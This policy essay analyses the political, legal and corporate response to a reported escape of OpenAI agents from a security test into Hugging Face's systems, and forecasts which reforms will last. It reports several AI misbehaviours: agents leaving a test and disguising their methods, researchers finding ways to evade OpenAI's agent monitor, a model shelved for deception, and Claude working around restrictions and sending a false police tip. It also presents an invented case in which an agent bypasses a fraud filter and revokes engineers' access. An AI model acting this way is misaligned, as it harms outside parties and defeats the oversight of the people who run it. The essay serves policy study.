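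Even so, senators of both parties told the Associated Press on 15 September that they expected nothing to pass. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," said Mark Warner, a Democrat (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote*). The break-in by 700 AI agents had apparently not been enough to make Congress act. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported the same day that Trump still opposed regulation.

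Time was short, so the next day Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill without the usual steps if no senator objects. His bill would require advanced AI models to have a shutdown mechanism controlled by the companies rather than the government. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. According to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul feared that such an open-ended rule would cover search engines and medical software, and proposed that a bipartisan committee study the risks first. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would cause more delay.

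Paul had a point about the drafting, since a rule for every advanced model would cover many uses that pose no danger. But after COVID-19 Congress never created the inquiry that members had proposed, and it might easily have failed to create a study committee too.

Bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Hawley, a Missouri Republican who had his own AI bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, pursued the break-in through the Homeland Security subcommittee he chairs. He invited Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to testify on 30 September, but Altman declined.

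*Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) describes a hearing where participants agreed more on the danger than on a remedy. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation group Apollo Research, called the recent incidents "our warning shots". Hawley wanted companies to pay for damage their systems cause. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested making companies strictly liable, meaning responsible even if they were not careless, for physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. Hugging Face suffered none of those, so Ohm's rule would probably not have applied to the break-in the senators had met to discuss.

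The senators then disagreed about China. Joni Ernst, a Republican, said China would not pause if the United States did, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, had similar worries. Ruben Gallego, also a Democrat, doubted that China would let AI agents operate unchecked when it censors the internet so heavily.

The bills have become stronger since then. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act draft and the revised FRONTIER Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. None of the three would override stronger state laws. Members of both parties have also proposed the investigating boards described earlier, to replace the Cyber Safety Review Board. But all these bills, like the one to renew the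 preparedness law, will lapse on 3 January unless Congress passes them first.

The executive branch has done more than Congress, but it acted late. In early December a White House body called the SI Force gave developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. That instruction came more than four months after OpenAI's announcement, whereas TSA issued its first binding order less than three weeks after the Colonial Pipeline attack. A later White House could also withdraw the instruction as easily as DHS removed all the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board.

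### Would the Kill Switch Act have covered the break-in?

The Kill Switch Act was inspired by one kind of event but written for another. It would require certain companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it. If the Secretary of Homeland Security decided that such an incident had occurred, the secretary could order the company to restrict or shut down the system. A company that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

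The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) defines four kinds of covered incident, each of which must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses. The table compares each definition with what happened in July, leaving the testing exception aside for now.

| Kind of incident | Would the break-in match? |
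|---|---|
| The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down | No sign of this |
| Unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage | No |
| The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | Possibly, since agents tried to disguise how they had done their tasks |
| Loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend | Yes |

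The break-in would be a good example of the fourth kind if not for the exception, which probably excludes it because OpenAI had launched the agents as part of a cybersecurity test. If so, OpenAI would have had no duty to report the break-in under the act, and the secretary would have had no power to act on it.

A government lawyer could reply that the test ended when the agents left it. The bill describes red-teaming as happening in a "controlled environment", and by 11 July the environment was clearly not controlled. Nobody at Hugging Face had agreed to take part in a test either. But the bill also exempts "other structured testing" without defining it, so OpenAI's lawyers would have a respectable argument. The attack was over in days, but a court might need months to decide which side was right.

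The bill's definition of a covered company causes a second difficulty. It applies to a company that operates a system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, makes "such technology" available to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. OpenAI as a whole easily meets these conditions. But the agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to customers, and an internal model that it had not released. If a court applied the conditions to each model separately, the internal model would fall outside the law. GPT-5.6 Sol might too, because a new model has no revenue from the previous year.

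The exception for tests has a sensible purpose. Developers ought to provoke bad behaviour in tests, and a company that had to report every instance to the government might test less. Exempting only tests that affect nobody outside the company would serve that purpose equally well. California's exception is already narrower, though the break-in probably does not meet the rest of the state's definition.

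Even with the gap closed, a 15-day deadline would not have made OpenAI disclose its involvement any sooner, because it did so ten days after the attack began. The bill would also give CISA 90 days to write the detailed rules without providing any money, and the agency has still not finished its cyber incident reporting rule.

### Two lawsuits that rely on existing laws

Lawsuits could go ahead without a new definition. On 29 September a non-profit group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in a California court under the state's law against unauthorised access to computers. The group seeks no damages, only an order forbidding OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. The law already forbids this, but if OpenAI broke a court order, it could be punished for contempt without the group having to prove the whole case again. OpenAI called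 the suit "completely without merit" but accepted that the breach was serious.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September, subpoenaed OpenAI on the 30th and sued on 16 November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that he relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are far older than its AI law. He accuses OpenAI of developing and testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and of misleading the public about it. His office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). In September, The Express Tribune carried a report that OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before the attack.

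The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, after publicly disclosing only 27 of those cases. Senator Andy Kim had worried at the hearing that many incidents go unreported. If Bonta is right, OpenAI did not publicly disclose about two-thirds of its own.

The fines may be small. The law allows $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, the company and the foundation. If a judge counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000. If the judge instead counted every user whom OpenAI allegedly misled, the total would be far larger. Bonta also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations and to change its practices under a court order. The order would matter most, because OpenAI could not abandon the changes later without going back to the judge.

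OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit singles the company out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. His list of what OpenAI has done since July includes detailed reports, stronger safeguards and a framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Both cases are at an early stage.

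### What the companies changed on their own

The companies moved faster than Congress, and some of their changes are substantial. OpenAI said in August that it was building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. It then let researchers from METR and Redwood Research spend three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system it uses to monitor its own agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that they found several ways for an agent to evade the monitoring, and that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good results.

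OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). This is the part of the response closest to what Birkland counts as learning. OpenAI might have extended the monitoring even without the break-in, and it will need to keep improving it. According to the California complaint, OpenAI published research in November finding that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable.

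Both OpenAI and Anthropic have also given outside assessors more access. In October Anthropic gave six METR staff access much like an employee's and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) says they can publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. These terms are better than the six days in summer. But the assessors, unlike bank examiners or the NRC's resident inspectors, do not work for a regulator that can punish the company.

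The most costly change was probably OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. In late September, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said the company had dropped the model because it fell short in tests of alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what its developers intend. The model had reportedly shown more deception and trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, but even a month's delay is expensive in such a competitive business. The company might have dropped GPT-6.1 Astra even if the break-in had never happened.

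The companies could reverse nearly all of this on their own. OpenAI could reduce its monitoring or relax its release standards by an internal decision, and outsiders might not find out for months. Removing the assessors quietly would be harder, because METR and the others could tell the public. Companies can drop voluntary commitments, as Anthropic did in February with its promise to pause development. For now, two things would hold the companies back. Weakening a safeguard during California's lawsuit would give Bonta an argument, and the White House expects auditors by the end of the year. A settlement could remove the first restraint, and a change of policy could remove the second.

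The companies' changes do better than any of the bills on some of the durability tests, because they have money, staff and daily use. But the changes have no basis in law, and they have not yet been tested by a new chief executive or a bad financial year.

### Anthropic's false police tip

Anthropic's disclosures give some support to OpenAI's claim that the problem is not unique to OpenAI. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

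In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police system marked the tip as spam, so it seems to have done no damage. The two months Anthropic took to detect and report it are more worrying. The police called that delay "unacceptable", as Fortune and The Business Times reported in October.

The tip itself was a minor failure, far less serious than the break-in. But a more plausible message might have sent detectives after an innocent person, and that could have continued for two months. A reporting deadline would have helped only a little, because most of these rules count from when the company becomes aware of an incident. The Kill Switch Act's 15 days would have begun only once someone at Anthropic noticed.

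Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the case. Suspending internet access also meant giving up useful tests, since live websites can reveal behaviour that a simulated web would miss. Its engineers will therefore have a reason to restore access, and nothing outside the company prevents them from doing so.

### Polls and public attention

Americans were worried about AI in the months after the break-in. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026). In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October, 64 per cent of adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8 per cent said too slowly. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus*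 (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll, without giving its date, in which 91 per cent wanted the government to set safety guardrails and 74 per cent did not trust the leaders of AI companies.

Each of these polls was taken only once, either after July or on an unstated date, so they cannot show whether the break-in raised public concern or how long any rise lasted. Monthly counts of news stories or internet searches would be a better test of Downs's cycle. The polls also measure only what people say they want, which Congress may not fund. Large majorities tell pollsters they favour disaster prevention, but Congress declined to fund most of the pandemic plan.

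The record in Congress gives a rough idea of how long attention lasted there. On 16 September, eight weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the November elections was "essentially shut". Kennedy thought a broader AI bill would probably be impossible in the weeks after the elections too. If interest followed Downs's pattern, members were moving on to other issues by mid-September.

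Political interest in AI has continued, at least so far. AI became an issue in the midterm campaigns, and the bills that members published in December go further than those of July. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) suggests that the election results could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. But the break-in was only one of several reasons for the continued interest. The resigning researcher's warning, the chief executives' call to slow down, Anthropic's disclosures and California's lawsuit each put AI back in the news, and it is hard to say how much attention the break-in would have held without them.

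## What the cases share and what they predict for an AI incident

Congress may still pass one of its AI bills, and earlier reforms give some idea of what would happen to it afterwards. The table compares 18 reforms and proposals with the five durability tests. Twelve still do at least part of what their founders intended.

| Reform | In law | Recurring money | Staff | Used between emergencies | Survived a change of leadership | Position in late 2026 |
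|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's preparedness requests | No | No | No | No | – | Never funded |
| White House pandemic office | Yes | A little | All gone by mid-2025 | Hardly | No | Emptied, partly revived in July |
| Medical preparedness programmes (PAHPA) | Lapsed in 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Running |
| mRNA vaccine projects | Only the agency behind them | Yes | Yes | Research only | No | Reversed |
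| State limits on health powers | Yes | None needed | None needed | Rarely, except in Idaho | Mostly untested | Entrenched |
| US sewage testing | General powers | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Running, with fewer sites |
| CDC forecasting centre | Budget line | Yes, but cut | Yes | Yes | Yes | Running, with less money |
| British exercises and pandemic strategy | No | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Partly | Running |
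| HERA | Partly | Until 2027 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Running |
| Africa CDC's wider powers | Yes | Mostly from donors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Running |
| Amended health regulations | Yes | No | In most countries | Yes | Not in the US | In force for most countries |
| Pandemic Agreement | Not in force | No | No | No | Not in the US | Stalled |
| Pandemic Fund | No | Pledges only | Yes | Yes | Partly | Running, far short of its target |
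| NRC inspectors and reporting duties | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Entrenched |
| INPO | No | Yes, from utilities | Yes | Yes | Yes | Entrenched |
| Pipeline security directives | Renewed yearly | Through TSA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Running |
| Cyber incident reporting law | Yes | Through CISA | Yes, but cut | Not yet | Partly | Unfinished |
| Cyber Safety Review Board | No | Through CISA | Part-time members | Occasionally | No | Reversed |

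Regular use distinguishes the twelve working reforms from the other six much better than legal status does. Eleven of the twelve have people who use them in an ordinary year, while nobody outside relied on any of the other six from month to month. The same share of each group, a third, rests fully on law (four of the twelve and two of the six). Money affects how big a reform is more than whether it exists.

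That result is less clear-cut than it looks. Biden's requests, the Pandemic Agreement and the cyber reporting law never took effect, so nobody could come to rely on them. Knowing that a reform lasted also makes it easy to find regular users for it.

A reform is harder to end when people use it or would lose something without it, but an official who is determined or short of money may end it anyway. The mRNA projects had money, staff and companies with a lot to lose, and one health secretary still ended them. Indiana's county health departments served people all year, yet legislators cut their new funding when revenue fell. The state limits on health powers also fit the pattern badly, because they have lasted even though they are mostly unused.

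### An argument that most AI reforms would fade

The pessimistic prediction for AI is a short argument:

1. Reforms last when they have routine users, recurring money and an actor who loses if they lapse.
2. Most proposed reforms for AI incidents lack these things.
3. Most of those reforms would therefore fade.

The argument does not work as written. Even if every reform with all three features lasted, reforms without them might last too. The argument also needs a claim about what happens to reforms that lack the features. The simplest claim, that a reform missing any of them will not last, conflicts with the table, because the sewage network has lasted without recurring money and the amended health regulations have lasted without any of their own.

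The cases better support a narrower claim, that a reform that needs staff seldom lasts unless people outside it want its work done even in years without a crisis. The White House pandemic office and the Cyber Safety Review Board had no such supporters. The claim doesn't apply to bans, because they need no staff. It is only a rule of thumb, since it rests on just two clear failures, both in Washington in 2025.

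Most of the AI proposals aimed at incidents lack users, as California's reporting law already does. An investigating board would be busy after a disaster but easy to forget until the next one, and an official with the power to shut down a model might never use that power.

Audits and licensing, by contrast, would give some companies a reason to defend the reforms once they were in place. Under the MONITOR Act, developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, so they would be the first to complain if the office that gave approvals lost its staff. American drug companies already depend on the FDA for approval in this way. They pay fees that help fund its reviewers, and Congress has renewed those fees every five years since 1992, most recently in 2022, a year before it let the main preparedness law lapse. Compulsory audits would also create audit firms that depend on the requirement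 for income. These AI reforms are therefore the most likely to last, but they are also the ones companies have most reason to fight before they pass.

"Fade" also covers two different failures. A bill can die in Congress, or it can become law and then lose its staff. So far, only the first could have happened to the AI bills. Eleven of them cleared committee in the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

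The odds have improved since then. Democrats won both chambers in November, although Trump had said he would become "Mr. Veto" if they did (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). Ted Lieu, the Kill Switch Act's Democratic sponsor, will hold the fourth-highest post in his party's House leadership from January (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*). Four months after the break-in, *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that members of both parties had formed a caucus to write AI safety laws, so if interest in Congress is fading as Downs's cycle predicts, it is fading slowly.

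### Ways in which AI may be different

COVID-19 lasted for years and cost trillions of dollars, so it may be only a partial guide to an AI incident that is over in a week. The backlash against health officials came from closed schools and lost jobs, while a rule about AI agents would restrict a few companies instead of the whole public. Outright bans on AI regulation modelled on Idaho's medical law therefore seem less likely. But reforms could still be neglected, because that happens after small emergencies too. The reporting law and review board that followed the Colonial shutdown have done worse than the sewage network.

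A single election also accounts for much of the American record. Six rows of the table show damage that followed the change of government in January 2025: the pandemic office, the mRNA projects, the review board, the health regulations, the Pandemic Agreement and the Pandemic Fund. Because they share a cause, they are closer to one observation than to six. Without that election the table would show far fewer reversals, but still plenty of neglect. Congress turned down Biden's requests while his own party controlled it, the preparedness law lapsed in 2023, and EU leaders cut HERA's parent programme in 2024. An AI reform passed in 2027 will in any case face a change of president in January 2029.

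The frequency of AI incidents is a better reason for optimism. Severe pandemics are usually decades apart, but in October alone Anthropic disclosed both the false police tip and an episode in which a model it was testing filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website, because the practice version of the form had failed to load. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, thinks the official reaction may matter more than the applications. The White House's SI Force said developers must disclose incidents immediately and put a senior defence official in charge of designing the process. If incidents keep coming, a reporting office will have the steady work that the pandemic office lacked.

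People can also get used to frequent incidents. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) models a type of AI incident as an infectious disease that can become endemic, stay under control while safeguards hold, and get out of control again if one fails. Ransomware can reasonably be called endemic. Attacks have continued since Colonial Pipeline paid its ransom, and CISA still has not finished its reporting rule. Frequent incidents give an office work to do only after someone has created it.

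Nobody has settled where COVID-19 came from, whereas OpenAI soon admitted responsibility for the break-in. A known culprit gives an attorney general someone to sue and makes it easier to apply Hawley's principle for AI damage, "if you break it, you pay for it" (quoted by Liu). But knowing who did it does not settle who is liable. Existing law may offer no clear answer for hacks by AI agents, according to *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026).

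When one company is blamed, the others can also escape blame. The public knew which companies ran Three Mile Island and the Colonial pipeline, but only the nuclear industry felt threatened as a whole. AI developers are probably somewhere in between. Customers frightened by one company's agents can switch to a rival's, but if Congress is frightened too, it might make every developer apply for a licence.

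Finally, so few companies build the most capable models that they could change their practices without any law, and OpenAI and Anthropic have already changed some. Nuclear utilities did the same through INPO, but they had captive customers, whereas OpenAI has rivals and lost sales by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. Because very few people have to agree, company action is quick but also fragile.

### Eight criteria for a warning shot

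In 2026, campaigners for a halt to superintelligence, meaning AI more intelligent than people, set out eight criteria an event would have to meet to lead to effective action. They graded possible future disasters as pass, uncertain or fail, and concluded that there may never be a warning shot that leads to an adequate response. The table applies their criteria to two past events. For COVID-19, the larger danger is another pandemic at least as bad.

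| Criterion | What it requires | COVID-19 | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event is plausible enough to expect | Pass, it happened | Pass, it happened |
| Timely | There is still time to prevent the larger danger | Pass | Uncertain, nobody knows how much time is left |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Pass | Fail, the public saw no damage |
| Sudden | People experience it as one moment | Pass, lockdowns came within weeks | Pass, it took two and a half days |
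| Unexpected | It goes well beyond what people had thought plausible | Pass for the public, fail for specialists | Uncertain, the scale was new but escapes in tests were not |
| Attributed | People connect the harm with the danger in question | Uncertain, its origin is disputed | Pass, OpenAI admitted it |
| Causing backlash | People turn against the risky activity | Mostly fail, many turned against health officials | Uncertain |
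| Response ready | A worked-out policy has well-placed supporters | Uncertain, plans existed but no draft treaty | Pass, with a gap |

The break-in scores lowest on the impression it makes, because several datasets and some credentials are hard to picture and nobody outside the two companies lost anything they would notice. More surprisingly, it may score highest on having a response ready. A House bill of 25 June would already have required developers to report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), and the Kill Switch Act was already in draft, though its exemption for tests leaves a gap.

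Backlash is the criterion most open to argument. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, imagines a terrorist using AI to make a biological weapon, after which AI laboratories insist that they must hurry to build a better AI for defence. Citing COVID-19 as a precedent, it argues that even a small chance that risky virus research had caused the pandemic should have been enough to end such research, which was continuing "largely unfettered" in August 2025. The United States did eventually ban federal funding for the most dangerous experiments, in 2026, so the pessimists were wrong to expect no reaction, though right that it would be slow.

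These criteria suit people who want AI development to stop, but they are too demanding for smaller aims such as inspections or incident reports. The utility executives who founded INPO, for example, were trying to save nuclear power. The criteria also cover events only until someone adopts a policy, and most of the problems in the table above begin then.

### When crises do produce lasting rules

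Wilkinson et al. (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, are more hopeful. Their paper for Chatham House compares the 2008 financial crisis, the WannaCry attack and COVID-19, and finds four factors that decide whether a crisis leads to effective rules:

- **Framing:** people see the event as a shared danger instead of one organisation's failure.
- **Authority:** someone whom others accept as legitimate can take decisions quickly.
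- **Pathways:** laws, forums or emergency procedures already exist to turn those decisions into action.
- **Incentives:** enough of the important players gain from keeping the reform.

The financial crisis had all four. Every major economy had banks in trouble at the same time, experts understood how the losses were spreading, and central banks already had emergency powers. Governments then passed tougher banking laws, agreed new capital rules and set up the Financial Stability Board, which is still at work almost 20 years later. Under one of the reforms, supervisors score the largest banks, and any bank above a certain score automatically faces closer supervision and has to hold more capital. A similar trigger for AI developers could tie inspections to how capable or widely used a model is, so that inspections wouldn't depend on anyone remembering July 2026.

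The break-in does poorly on these factors. One company had harmed another, so other governments had little at stake. Authority is scattered among the White House, the Commerce Department, DHS and the states, and the best pathway was California's old consumer protection law. Chatham House also considers a crisis less likely to lead to lasting rules if people can blame particular actors instead of admitting that they are all vulnerable, so the ease of blaming OpenAI may have reduced the chances of such rules. The paper covers only three cases, chosen because they differ, so it can suggest which conditions matter but not how much. It argues that crises frequently produce "governance of some kind" (Chatham House), not that every crisis produces good rules.

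Even a strong reaction to a disaster may address the wrong danger. In GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015), Nick Beckstead, then at the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder of work on global risks, asked whether a catastrophe that killed hundreds of millions of people might at least prepare the survivors for one that could kill everyone. He doubted it, because people's reactions are too specific to the disaster they experienced. The 1918 influenza pandemic still helps to justify spending on biosecurity, but it did little to alert people to the danger of nuclear weapons.

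A reader replied that a disaster caused by poor coordination might teach people to coordinate better in general. Beckstead thought any protection this gave would be "issue-specific". He pointed out that coordination failures had helped cause many wars, and that those wars had not made countries noticeably better at coordinating on climate change.

His worry also applies to much smaller events. Britain prepared for influenza but faced a coronavirus. Congo's health workers had a vaccine for the Zaire virus but faced Bundibugyo. In AI, Representative Suhas Subramanyam responded to the break-in by asking for containment language in the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Better containment would help with the next agent that escapes from a test, but not with an agent that a customer has deliberately let into its systems.

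### An invented case: two days without payments

Suppose a company processes card payments and wages for nine million people in four American states. It uses an AI agent, built on a leading developer's model, to fix software faults. In March 2027, while clearing a backlog, the agent decides that a fraud filter is causing the delay and starts rerouting payments around it. When engineers undo the changes, the agent revokes their access. Payments stop for two days, until the company rebuilds the system from a backup. Shops lose sales, and many people get their wages late. The damage comes to $60 million, and nobody is hurt.

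For the first few hours, nobody knows that an AI agent is responsible. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* warns that AI failures could spread through connected networks within minutes and be hard to attribute at first. People might well mistake the incident for an ordinary outage. Giella reports that when outages hit email, air travel and banking in November 2026, officials investigated and ruled out a coordinated attack by another country.

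**After one month**, the cause is public. The processor has disconnected the agent. The developer has published an account of the failure and stopped its agents from changing other users' access. Two congressional committees have held hearings, and members have introduced five bills. Banking regulators have done the most useful work, because they already examine banks and the firms that run the banks' systems. They have ordered payment companies to list every agent that can alter a live system.

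The failure fell below the thresholds in California's law, so the law did not require the developer to report it. The Kill Switch Act would fit this incident much better than it fits the break-in, because the agent was working for a customer, outside any test, and pursuing a goal that nobody intended. But engineers ended the failure long before the developer's report would have been due.

**After six months**, in September 2027, the hearings have stopped. One bill has passed the House. The regulators have turned their emergency order into standing rules that require a person to approve any change an agent makes to payment routes, and require companies to practise running without the agent once a year. Several banks have written the same terms into their contracts. The developer's new monitoring team has 30 people.

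**After two years**, a new president has been in office for two months. Examiners still ask about agents, because the question is on their list, and the yearly drill still happens. The contract terms have spread because lawyers copy old contracts. The monitoring team has merged with another and is down to 12 people. A federal study of AI failures in critical services came out in 2028, and no official had to reply to it. Hospitals and power companies, which have different regulators, have changed very little.

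### Six forecasts

The forecasts below are for March 2029, two years after an incident like this one. The likelihoods are rough judgements based on the cases, so a difference between 60 and 65 per cent is not meaningful.

| Area | Forecast | Likelihood | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company practice | The developer still has most of its new limits on agents | 70% | Assessors, a court case or a leak shows that it dropped them |
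| Reporting duties | An American law makes developers report failures of this size, even with no injuries | 65% | A developer can still lawfully keep such a failure from every authority |
| Investigating body | No permanent federal body with its own staff and subpoena power has published a report on an AI incident | 85% | Such a body publishes one |
| Shutdown powers | Congress has given no official an explicit power to order a shutdown | 60% | Such a law takes effect |
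| Standing budgets | Federal AI incident response has had no budget line of its own for two years running | 80% | Two consecutive spending laws include one |
| International arrangements | No binding agreement on telling other countries about AI incidents is in force | 95% | One comes into force |

The figure for company practice is fairly high because customers would want the limits too, which was not true of most changes OpenAI made after July 2026. Competition is the main threat to the limits. If a rival's agents fix faults faster because they need fewer approvals, the developer will be tempted to require fewer too.

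New incident reporting rules are the most likely legal change, since states can act without Congress. California could lower its thresholds in an ordinary legislative session, but federal law might prevent that. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from imposing new incident reporting duties on developers, although a later outline from one of its sponsors would keep stronger state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast. The estimate is no higher than 65 per cent because, as CISA's record shows, a law can exist for years before anyone has to file a report.

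An investigating body is the least likely of the domestic reforms to succeed. Congress dropped its COVID-19 commission, and DHS removed every member of the Cyber Safety Review Board in a day. Temporary inquiries are much easier to start. Toh (2026) argues in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* that Congress itself should examine systemic failures, and it probably would after an incident that stopped payments for two days. But a committee's inquiry ends with the Congress that began it, as the House subcommittee on COVID-19 did.

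Shutdown powers are the hardest to predict. They have sponsors in both parties and would cost almost nothing, which makes a bill easier to pass. Bill Gates objects that AI systems cannot yet seize computers and resist being switched off, and he would require monitoring instead. He is partly right, because the agents of July 2026 did get into another company's computers, but nobody has shown that they resisted a shutdown. The government may also feel less need for a new power after using export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models in June. If Congress did pass a shutdown law, it would probably remain in force for decades, as the limits on health officials may, but by 2035 DHS might have nobody who knew how to use it.

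A separate budget line would face the same difficulty as Biden's preparedness requests, and fewer companies would ask for the money. A new regulator in the Commerce Department could pay for some incident work out of its general budget, but a later director could move that money elsewhere.

The international forecast is the least likely to be wrong because the hypothetical incident stays within one country. The Three Mile Island accident did too, and its main effects abroad were better training and, from 1982, voluntary safety reviews by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Countries adopted a binding convention on notifying each other of nuclear accidents only after fallout from Chernobyl had crossed borders. AI has no comparable agency, and the pandemic negotiations have shown how long it can take to agree on one annex.

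A second incident of similar size within six months might raise the figure for reporting to 80 per cent and the figure for an investigating body from 15 to about 30, because there would be cases for both to work on while members of Congress were still paying attention. The international figure would hardly change unless the second failure also stopped payments in another country.
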